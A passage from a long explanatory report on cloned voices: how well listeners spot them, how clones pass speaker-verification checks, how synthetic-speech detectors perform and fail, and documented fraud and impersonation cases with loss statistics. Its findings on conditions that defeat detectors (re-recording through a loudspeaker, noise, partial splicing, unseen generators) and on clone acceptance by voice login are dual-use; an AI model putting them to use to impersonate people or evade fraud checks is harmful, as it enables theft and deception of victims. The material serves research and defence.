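| Systems | 13 | 138 |
| Accuracy on fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Players recognised fakes almost as often as in 2021, but they now mistook more than a third of the real recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift". They argue that the main danger of cloned speech may be that people stop believing genuine recordings, which would weaken audio as evidence in court, in journalism and in private life.

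Players called more real clips fake, and they also became worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Calculated from the averages, $d'$, which measures that ability, dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake, and their accuracy on fakes would have risen. Instead it fell slightly. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that players are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis.

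It is also uncertain whether the public has become more distrustful. Lavan and colleagues saw a larger shift within a single day. Listeners called 81% of real recordings human when these were mixed with invented voices, but another group called only 62% of the same recordings human when they were mixed with the much better clones. Listeners seem to judge each voice against the others they have just heard. The 2026 game included fakes from much better systems than those of 2021, so the same effect could explain some or all of the drop.

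The real clips also changed, because two of the three collections that supplied them appeared after the 2021 game. Another possible cause is the mix of real and fake clips. Müller and Choong designed the game to play a real clip half the time. But unless they averaged in some other way, the overall accuracy they report, 68.7%, fits their separate figures for real and fake clips only if nearly two-thirds of the judgments were on fakes. Players who learn the answer after every round would soon notice such an imbalance and lean towards answering "fake".

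### Which systems fooled the players

Accuracy varied considerably with the type of system.

| Type of system | Accuracy on its fakes |
|---|---|
| Commercial | 61.3% |
| Autoregressive language models | 65.9% |
| Older sequence-to-sequence models, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% |
| Flow matching | 76.8% |
| Fakes from ASVspoof 5, a detection contest | 85.9% |

The overall accuracy on fakes hardly changed because the 138 systems include many older ones that are still easy to detect, and these offset the newer ones.

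In the table, autoregressive speech appears more convincing than flow-matching speech, but the categories don't cleanly separate the two approaches. Müller and Choong count CosyVoice as a flow-matching system, although an autoregressive language model generates its speech tokens. They also put XTTS in its own category, although it is built around a GPT-style model. The flow-matching figure therefore combines systems without an autoregressive stage, such as F5-TTS, with at least one system that has one.

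Players' overall accuracy on fakes, 71.2%, would have been higher if the game had used equal numbers of clips from each system. Instead, it weighted each system by roughly one minus the players' accuracy on it so far, so a system they caught 60% of the time appeared about four times as often as one they caught 90% of the time. The 2021 game used the same rule.

The players were mostly young volunteers in a game about spotting fakes. They improved with practice, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, and then levelled off. Age and native language made little difference. People who rated themselves as computer experts did about four points better than the rest.

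Müller works for the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and for Resemble AI, whose voice generator is one of the commercial systems in the study. The abstract also overstates the accuracy of the automatic detector that ran alongside the players, giving it as more than 94.5% "across all conditions". That figure is the average, and the paper reports 83.7% for autoregressive systems.

### Clones that are easier to understand

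Voice clones can be easier to understand in noise than the people they copy. Patti Adank of University College London and Han Wang of the University of Roehampton used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of ten people from different parts of England, then played sentences by the clones and the originals over steady noise. According to their abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*, 80 listeners heard the sentences at four noise levels, from somewhat quieter than the voice to clearly louder.

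The listeners typed what they heard, and got 67.5% of the clones' words right and 54.1% of the originals', according to Dolan (2026) in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, but the preprint, *Cloned voices are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*, and much of the news coverage give "up to 20%".

In an interview for Across Acoustics' *How Intelligible Are Cloned Voices?*, Adank said the gain varied from about 5% for some voices to 23% for others, which left the clones more alike in clarity than the human speakers. She later got the same result with 40 listeners aged 45 to 65.

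The clones had steadier pitch and loudness from one moment to the next than the originals, and a cleaner harmonic structure. Adank suspects that this smoothness makes them easier to follow, but she could not test this because ElevenLabs gives users no control over these features. Listeners also judged the clones' accents to be slightly stronger, perhaps because the software had muddled the regional features of the originals. Adank recalled that about three minutes of speech went into each clone, while Dolan gives 348 seconds, or almost six minutes.

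Cloning software can make speech clearer than the original, which fits the very low word error rates on Seed-TTS-eval. The added clarity helps someone who needs a replacement voice, but it also means that the copy is not exact. When listeners heard the same sentence from the person and from the clone, they picked out the person 70% of the time.

Before the researchers told the 80 listeners about the clones, Adank asked them all whether anything had seemed strange, and none of them mentioned artificial voices.

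### Listeners who are not on their guard

Most of these studies probably overestimate how well people would spot cloned voices in everyday life, because they tell listeners in advance that some of the voices are fake. Barrington and colleagues make this point about their own results. A person who answers the phone is thinking about what the caller wants rather than whether the voice is real.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to recreate some of this context. They asked 47 people to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark any part of a recording that sounded fake. The synthetic speech came from several systems, including CosyVoice and ElevenLabs, and the clips had faint everyday noise in the background. Half of the clips were part real and part synthetic, a quarter were entirely synthetic, and a quarter were entirely real.

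Some participants read that the recordings came from a promising new technology, and others read that an attacker was targeting the platform. The researchers also varied whether a label described the source as trustworthy, and whether participants first saw a pleasant or unpleasant picture. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. However, listeners rated synthetic and human clips differently on qualities such as expressiveness, which suggests that they heard a difference even when they did not mark the clips as synthetic.

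Listeners detected fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance, but this result depends heavily on the scoring. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second slices and counted how many the listener had marked. A listener who correctly suspected a ten-second fake but marked only the two seconds that gave it away would score about 20%.

A more realistic test would be a conversation in which people don't expect a synthetic voice. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) used this test more than a year before VALL-E appeared. Participants spoke with an interviewer who used a synthetic voice, and the researchers asked them only afterwards whether they had been suspicious and how well they knew the voice.

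### Familiar voices and telephone lines

A parent who gets a call in a clone of their child's voice knows the real voice far better than the listeners in these experiments knew the voices they judged. The speakers in the studies by Barrington, Lavan, Varadhan and their colleagues were volunteers and actors, almost certainly strangers to the listeners. In the identity test, listeners had only one clip of the real person to compare with the clone.

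Knowing the speaker could make a clone easier or harder to detect. A relative may notice a wrong intonation that a stranger would miss, but may also recognise the voice at once and stop listening critically. Lavan and colleagues mention their earlier experiments, in which listeners rated clones of strangers as warmer and more competent than the real recordings. For familiar voices, including the listeners' own, favourable ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the real voice. These experiments measured impressions, so they don't show how often a clone would deceive a friend or relative.

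The listeners also heard much better sound than a phone call provides. Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, and calls often add compression and background noise. A call could therefore hide the "digital" quality that most often revealed that open systems' speech was synthetic in the study by Varadhan and colleagues. But it could also make real callers sound less natural, so the effect on listeners' accuracy is hard to predict.

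Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of reference speech per clone, and Adank and Wang used three to six minutes. Their results therefore don't show how close a clone can come to human speech when it is made from the three seconds that developers advertise. Most of the evidence on clones from such short recordings comes from the developers' own tests.

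## How machines judge cloned voices

Speaker verification software checks whose voice a recording contains, and synthetic speech detection software checks whether a machine produced it. A good clone can pass the first check and fail the second, because verification models are trained to tell speakers apart, not to detect synthetic speech.

### Thresholds and the equal error rate

A bank that offers voice login first records the customer and stores an embedding of the recording. When a caller claims to be that customer, the system computes an embedding of the caller's voice and scores how similar the two embeddings are, as for speaker similarity (SIM). It accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

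Suppose a bank tries out its system on ten customers and ten other people who claim to be them.

| Callers | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.31, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83 |
| Other people | -0.05, 0.02, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the system wrongly rejects one customer, who scored 0.31, and wrongly accepts one impostor, who scored 0.38. Both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER means the system separates customers from impostors better. A bank that worries more about fraud than about annoying its customers would choose a higher threshold. At 0.50, the system accepts no impostors but rejects two of the ten customers.

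If a clone of a customer's voice scores 0.63, the bank can reject it only by setting a threshold that also rejects five of the ten customers. The EER doesn't reflect this risk because the bank measured that rate with impostors who spoke in their own voices.

### Cloning models aim at the same score

Developers evaluate cloned voices by speaker similarity, the same kind of score that voice login depends on. Arık and colleagues already used a verification model for this in 2018, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) lists speaker similarity among the usual measures, along with word error rate and predicted quality. Some developers also use the score in training. Alibaba used it to choose the better version of a sentence for CosyVoice 2, and Park and colleagues rewarded their model directly for a higher score. Better cloning therefore tends to weaken voice login, even if nobody intends that.

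In Zhu and colleagues' LibriSpeech test, pairs of real recordings had an average SIM of 0.690, and OmniVoice's clones averaged 0.729. If the two sets of scores have a similar spread, no threshold on that verification model could accept most real speakers and reject most clones. But the test is easier for clones than a bank's check would be, because SIM usually compares a clone with the same recording that the cloning model copied, while a bank compares the caller with its own recording of the customer. Banks may also use other verification models, so acceptance rates have to be measured directly.

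Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open systems. They set their verification model's threshold so that it would accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
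| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 43.1% | 0.558 |

According to Hong and colleagues, two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, which puts many of the clones within the normal range for the real speaker. However, each clone came from 20 minutes of speech, far more than the few seconds that zero-shot systems need. The abstract refers to "commercial speaker verification systems", but the experiment used a research model that the team trained themselves.

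*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports similar results for voices copied with a single TTS model. The verification model had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.0% on real people. At the EER threshold, it accepted 51.7% of the copies, compared with 1.4% of the built-in voices the copies started from. At a looser threshold, meant to accept 5% of impostors, it accepted 89.1% of the copies.

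Both experiments show that a verification model can be very accurate with ordinary impostors and still accept about half or more of the clones. Neither used a bank's own system or a telephone line, so the acceptance rate at a real bank could be higher or lower.

### Voice login at banks

Concern about voice login is older than the current models. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) mentions reports that voice cloning could fool financial institutions that identify customers by voice. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which synthetic speech passed the voice checks of the messaging app WeChat and Amazon's Alexa.

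Hong and colleagues conclude that a voice check alone is unlikely to give reliable protection. They recommend multi-factor authentication, which also requires another proof of identity, such as a password or a device the customer owns. Two of the authors work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, but they don't announce any change in the bank's policy.

A bank can also check each caller for synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested systems combining this check with speaker verification. The organisers' verification model had an EER of about 5% with ordinary impostors and a much higher one with synthetic speech. Each system received a score that penalised rejected customers, accepted impostors and accepted fakes, so lower was better. Verification alone scored 0.687, while the best combined system scored 0.076. Adding a detector can therefore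 prevent much of the error that synthetic speech causes, provided that it can detect the fakes used.

### How a detector works

Most current detectors combine a large pre-trained speech model with a much smaller classifier. The speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual relative XLS-R (trained on 436,000 hours of speech), turns a clip into a sequence of vectors. The classifier turns those vectors into a single score for how likely the clip is to be real. Developers train the detector on clips labelled real or fake. Unlike a watermark detector, it doesn't need the maker of the speech generator to embed a hidden mark in the audio.

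Detectors work much better with a large speech model. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 open detectors on 14 datasets. The best used the large speech model XLS-R and had an average equal error rate (EER) of 13.8%. AASIST, a popular classifier that works directly on the waveform, averaged 34.5% without XLS-R.

A detector looks for traces left by the last stage of speech generation, which turns an internal representation into sound. Hong and colleagues mention that vocoders leave breaks in the phase of the sound wave (its position within each cycle) and distorted formants. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *CodecFake+* that the traces left by neural codecs depend mainly on whether the codec separates kinds of information, such as voice and content, and whether its decoder works with frequencies instead of the waveform.

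VALL-E produces speech with EnCodec's decoder, so its output should carry traces of EnCodec. Chen and colleagues use this link to make training data for detectors without access to VALL-E or similar models, many of which are not public. They pass real recordings through a codec and label the result as fake. Their dataset contains speech from 31 codec models for training and clips from 17 speech generators for testing. They also found that more natural-sounding clips were harder to detect.

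The weakness of this approach is that a codec trace shows only that a recording has passed through a codec. Engineers are developing neural codecs for ordinary voice calls, so real speech may increasingly carry the same traces. Real speech compressed by a neural codec is already labeled inconsistently across datasets, as fake in CodecFake+ and as real in ASVspoof 5.

The company Neural Defend tested its own detector on two datasets. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector correctly classified 99.8% of the EnCodec-compressed clips in ASVspoof 5, but labelled 98.6% of the codec-processed recordings in CodecFake+ as fake. Because similar processing led to opposite answers, the detector must respond to something besides codec traces that differs between the datasets, perhaps the source recordings or the codec settings.

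Another test shows how strongly the detector responds to codecs. It flagged about a third of the clips when an editing program had replaced a single word in a real recording, and all of them when the whole recording had passed through the editor's codec.

Detectors can also learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with the voice. If the pauses in a dataset's fakes differ from those in its real recordings, a detector can use the silence to tell them apart. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore uses versions of older test sets with the non-speech parts removed. The ASVspoof 5 organisers cut the silence at the start and end of every test clip.

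### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of contests in detecting synthetic speech. The most recent one that developers commonly cite is ASVspoof 5, held in 2024. Earlier editions used studio recordings of about a hundred people. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues took real speech from a collection of English audiobooks in which more than 4,000 readers recorded themselves on many different devices.

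The training set has 18,797 real clips and 163,560 fakes from eight systems. The main test set uses different speakers and has 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes from 16 other systems. Contributors tuned or altered many of the fakes to mislead detectors. The test set also covers 11 kinds of compression and transmission, including MP3, EnCodec and several telephone codecs.

The table shows how error rates have changed. The Whispeak figures come from the Speech DF Arena leaderboard, and Selvarajan and colleagues caution that the leaderboard may not use every test clip.

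| Detector | Date | EER |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, the better of two baselines | 2024 | 29.1% |
| Best entry, supplied training data only | 2024 | 8.6% |
| Best entry, outside data allowed | 2024 | 2.6% |
| Whispeak (commercial) | September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Whispeak V2 (commercial) | November 2026 | 0.7% |
| ARCAS 290M (commercial) | November 2026 | 0.14% |

ARCAS made 521 errors on 680,774 clips, so the contest's test set is close to solved. The result is less reassuring because the fakes come from old systems such as YourTTS, XTTS and the much older MaryTTS. Only YourTTS and XTTS were used to clone voices without further training. The set has no fakes from CosyVoice, Spark-TTS or their successors. Players in Müller and Choong's listening game also found the ASVspoof 5 fakes easier to recognise than any other type reported above.

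Neural Defend evaluated its own product. It did not fine-tune the product for individual benchmarks, but the training data could still have included the same generators that the benchmarks use.

### MLAAD

Müller, Kawa and colleagues regularly expand the Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset (*MLAAD*, 2024) to keep up with new speech generators. The first version, released in January 2024, had 63 hours of synthetic speech from 21 TTS models. Version 11, from September 2026, has 1,154 hours in 54 languages from 205 models, including Spark-TTS, Qwen3-TTS, OmniVoice and dots.tts.

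For each combination of model and language, MLAAD contains speech generated from 1,000 texts. The texts come from an existing collection of audiobooks and speeches and are translated where necessary. Models that can clone voices receive a recording from the same collection as reference speech. MLAAD contains only fakes, and the real recordings come from that collection.

MLAAD is mainly a resource for training, and it has no single best error rate because its contents keep changing. Müller and colleagues trained three detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on eight. Training on MLAAD and training on the older ASVspoof 2019 each gave the best results on four of the eight test datasets. The best detector classified 71.8% of MLAAD clips correctly.

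The same detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019, got 91.6% right on a later ASVspoof dataset but only 51.3% on WaveFake, a collection of vocoder output. Training on MLAAD raised the best WaveFake result to 97.2%, although with a different detector. Müller and colleagues tested only the first version of MLAAD. They expect better results from later versions, which seems likely because those versions are more varied, but they have not tested this.

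### Unfamiliar generators and recordings

Detectors are much less accurate on speech that differs from their training data. The three examples below all combine a classifier with XLS-R.

| Tested by | Familiar test | EER | Unfamiliar test | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Generators used in training | 0.8% | Eight other generators | 24.8% |
| Dowerah and colleagues | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | CodecFake, speech from neural codecs | 33.4% |
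| Li and colleagues | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | Social media recordings | 49.4% |

An EER of 50% is no better than chance. The test by Hong and colleagues used only 326 clips, so its figure is rough, but the other two datasets are much larger.

The third example, *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses 24,529 clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, collected from seven social media platforms. All 11 detectors tested had an EER between 40% and 50%. Changing the training data helped more than changing the detector. One design's EER fell from 49.4% when trained on ASVspoof 2019 to 27.7% when trained on SpoofCeleb. Some labels may be wrong, because Li and colleagues identified some of the fakes by what the person appeared to say, such as a statement that contradicted the person's known views.

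ARCAS had an EER of 11.1% on the same clips, by far the best result yet. At its normal threshold, it caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real recordings. More than 70% of the fakes it missed scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake, so lowering the threshold would catch few of them.

Detection accuracy varied widely by language. ARCAS caught 97% of the Spanish fakes but only 23% of the Russian ones, although the test included just 44 Russian fakes. On another dataset, it wrongly flagged 22% of real Polish recordings. A bank or platform that relied on the overall error rate could treat some groups of speakers much worse than others.

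Detection of speech from codec language models has improved quickly, at least for commercial products. In September 2025, every open detector in the comparison by Dowerah and colleagues had an EER of at least 33% on CodecFake, while the three commercial detectors had EERs of 0.9%, 1.2% and 33.0%. By November 2026, ARCAS had an EER of 1.6% on the 17 generators in CodecFake+, which include VALL-E, MaskGCT and NaturalSpeech 3, compared with 8.1% for the best earlier result.

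That test has only 931 fakes, from systems published before March 2025. The detector in Müller and Choong's study also did worst on autoregressive systems. So it is uncertain how well detectors recognise the newest cloning models.

Telephone compression seems to be a smaller problem than unfamiliar generators. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall EER of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5. Its EER ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% across types of compression and from 0.5% to 7.7% across types of fake. For ARCAS, the EER was 0.13% with the codec of older mobile networks and 0.05% without compression.

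Noise and echo reduce detectors' accuracy more. With background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector rose from 0.8% to 16.2%. Adding noise to the training data brought it down to 2.6%. Dowerah and colleagues found that echo raised the error rates of three open detectors by about half.

The detector ARCAS caught 99.8% of clean digital fakes from 11 recent cloning systems, but only 58% after someone had played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. So a detector that performs well on a phone company's audio may do poorly on a video of someone else's screen. ARCAS also missed nearly all clips that were less than a tenth synthetic, flagging 4% of them in one dataset and 2% in another.

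A detector with a low equal error rate (EER) can still mislabel many clips, because testers calculate the EER at the threshold where the detector mislabels real and fake clips at the same rate. A user has to choose a threshold without knowing which clips are fake. In tests by Li and colleagues, one detector had an EER of 7.3% on a collection of celebrity recordings, but at its actual threshold it labeled only 56% of the clips correctly.

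### When clones are rare

Suppose a phone company checks a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real calls. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the other 999,900 calls), so only about one alarm in 527 is correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are clones, $h$ the share of clones that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

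$$P(\text{clone} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.0001, and the result is 0.19%. Catching all 100 clones would raise it only to 0.20%, because nearly all the alarms come from real calls. If staff took two minutes to check each alarm, checking the alarms from the million calls would take about 1,670 hours.

The false-alarm rate matters far more, as ARCAS's own results show when applied to the same million calls.

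| Detector | False-alarm rate | Clones caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| ARCAS, as on social media recordings | 4.3% | 79 | About 42,600 | 1 in 540 |
| ARCAS, as on ASVspoof 5 | 0.16% | 100 | About 1,600 | 1 in 17 |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one real call in 10,000.

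A detector that does well in a contest may be poorly tuned for screening calls, where fakes may be much rarer. The main metric in ASVspoof 5 assumes that 5% of clips are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate then counts $0.1 \times 0.95/0.05 = 1.9$ times as much as the share of fakes missed. With one clone in 10,000 calls and the same relative harms, it should count about 1,000 times as much.

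The same detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. Suppose a bank checks only callers who ask to send a large sum to a new account, and 100 of 1,000 such calls are clones. The detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

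## What cloned voices have been used for

Criminals have used cloned voices to fake kidnappings, pose as officials and order company payments. Other people have cloned the voices of politicians and performers without permission. Few public cases include an analysis of the audio, so the evidence of cloning is usually a victim's memory of the voice, a police statement or a prosecutor's allegation.

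### Relatives in trouble

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from an unknown number one morning in May and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what she took to be her daughter, crying and apologising, before the man cut the voice off. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the grocery store where he had promised to release her, Del Mastro rang her and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

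The only public evidence of cloning in this case is that Del Mastro recognised the voice. A short burst of panicked crying contains little of what normally identifies a speaker, so an actor or an unrelated recording might have had the same effect. Local police are investigating.

*Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call* (Patton, 2026) describes a July 2026 call in Boone County, Missouri, in which the victim's phone displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded money. Callers can falsify the number that a phone displays, which is called spoofing, and the phone then shows the name stored for that number. Spoofing doesn't require AI, and it gives listeners a reason to believe the voice before they hear it.

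In an example from September 2026, a caller may have used a cloned voice in a live conversation. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who wrote on X that a caller with his wife's voice had asked for their credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He kept the caller talking and noticed an odd rhythm, but he thought the replies came too quickly for AI and suspected a voice filter.

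Some cloning systems start speaking within about a tenth of a second, so a fast reply no longer rules out AI, but a person using voice conversion would fit his description equally well. He made no recording, so the only evidence for the case is a single social media post.

### Callers who pose as officials

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, calls Moser the sheriff, but she also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon and links to a local news story that describes the man whose voice was cloned as a captain. Blackmon said the scammers had used Moser's picture as well as his voice.

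Scammers used cloned voices of deputies to try to get money from residents, according to *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026). The article gives no figure for losses, and its evidence that AI was used is Blackmon's statement. It also mentions scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania in the same week, in which callers threatened people over missed jury duty or arrest warrants. Those reports don't mention cloning, only that some callers sounded like local officers, which could mean a clone, a good mimic or a local accent.

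In May 2025, the FBI warned that someone was impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The aim was to get into the personal accounts of the targets, who included other current and former officials. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists this warning and a December 2025 warning that the impersonation was continuing.

In July 2025, news organisations reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The cable described the messages as AI-generated, and officials told reporters that the attempts had failed.

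### Company payments

The largest reported losses come from companies, where one employee can send millions. In early 2024, Hong Kong police announced that fraudsters had tricked a finance worker into paying out HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. His employer was later identified as Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Arshad, the worker at first suspected phishing, but then joined a video call in which all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos, so the worker probably had little real conversation during the call.

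A larger case became public in November 2026, when the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over an alleged $129 million fraud. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Police arrested two of the accused in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and the US has requested their extradition.

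*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, outlines the alleged method. An accounting employee received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief executive about a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee was then told to contact a lawyer at a major firm, but the lawyer was another impostor, who gave instructions for the payments.

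Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. No court has yet tested the allegation that the group used AI. Even by the prosecutors' account, people did much of the impersonation themselves. One of the accused, who mainly posed as lawyers from the UK, had a handwritten script for the calls.

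Cole briefly mentions another large loss, from February 2026, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million.

### Politics

The best-documented political case is a recorded phone call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. In the recording, a copy of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

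The evidence of cloning is unusually good in this case because the people responsible admitted it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, said he had commissioned the call. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that he had made the audio with ElevenLabs software and that Kramer had paid him $150 for it. Nobody has shown that the call changed the result. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate.

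In July 2024, a video imitating a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement used a clone of her voice to mock her. Its maker had labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it with his much larger audience without the label, creating a risk that viewers would think it was real.

### Performers and public figures

Voice actors can lose control over their work, and possibly future income, when their voices are cloned. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York actors, sued the voice-cloning company Lovo in 2024. According to their complaint, anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr had paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings, supposedly for research and test scripts. Lehrman later heard what he recognised as his own voice in a podcast about AI and entertainment. The actors allege that the clients worked for Lovo and that the company sold clones of both voices under invented names.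 Since Lovo's business is synthetic speech, the main dispute is about permission rather than whether anyone used AI.

In another case, even the use of AI was uncertain. In January 2024, the comedy podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special in an imitation of the voice of George Carlin, a comedian who died in 2008, and presented it as the work of an AI. After Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman for one of the hosts said a human had written the whole script.

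Fraudsters also use famous voices to advertise. Cole mentions an earlier investigation into YouTube advertisements that used cloned celebrity voices, and the FBI describes fake investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and company heads. In these scams, listeners know the voice from broadcasts but don't know the speaker personally, so they can't check who is speaking by asking a private question or calling a familiar number.

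### What the FBI figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. Its report on 2025 is the first to count complaints related to AI. IC3 received 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses in total.

The table shows the types of crime closest to the cases above. "Business email compromise" covers fraud in which someone impersonates an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, even when part of it happens by phone.

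| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

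Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to fake emergencies, a type of confidence and romance fraud that the FBI calls "distress" scams. The FBI gives this figure in its chapter on AI but doesn't make clear whether all of these calls involved a suspected voice clone.

None of these figures measures voice cloning. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages. It could also include a fake investment scheme that promised profits from AI trading, even if the criminals used no AI. More than two-thirds of the AI-related losses are in investment fraud, where voice cloning is only one of several possible uses of AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI's definition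 doesn't require confirmation that AI was used.

The count also misses cases, because a victim who doesn't suspect a clone won't mention one. The $129 million case suggests the gap could be large, since that alleged fraud alone is more than four times the year's total for AI-related business email compromise. The comparison is rough because the alleged fraud lasted more than a year and some victims were outside the United States.

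The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI. To estimate how many cases victims missed, investigators would need to examine a sample of complaints that don't mention AI.

Average losses are also inconclusive. Business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. AI may make the fraud more effective, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover a clone. For government impersonation, the averages were close, at about $27,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $25,000 overall. In confidence and romance fraud, complaints that mentioned AI had a lower average loss than complaints overall.

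### Other estimates

People reported losing about $16 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They lost $3.5 billion of that to impostors, including about $920 million to people posing as the government and nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses. The FTC didn't publish a figure for fraud involving AI with these totals.

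The FTC and FBI totals can't be added together because the same loss may appear in both. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains that the FTC's database combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. It also quotes an FTC official as saying that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses because many victims never come forward.

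A few large losses can make up most of such totals. Among Americans aged 60 and over, individual losses of at least $100,000 made up $1.6 billion of the $2.4 billion reported in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). A change in the total may therefore be a poor measure of how many people receive scam calls.

British figures also don't show how often the voice was synthetic. UK Finance, the trade body for banks, counted about £451 million lost in 2024 to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades a customer to make a transfer. It sorts cases by the story the criminal told, such as a call from the bank or an order from a chief executive, so its categories show only how often impersonation works.

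Surveys can reach victims who never contact the authorities. Arshad cites one by the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that scams cost 15 million American adults about $68 billion in 2025. According to the survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Arshad notes that this figure may be too low, because victims don't always realise AI was used.

The 12% figure may also be too high, because some victims may well blame AI for a call from an ordinary human impostor. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes. The figure is a share of scams rather than of money, and it covers fake pictures and videos as well as voices.

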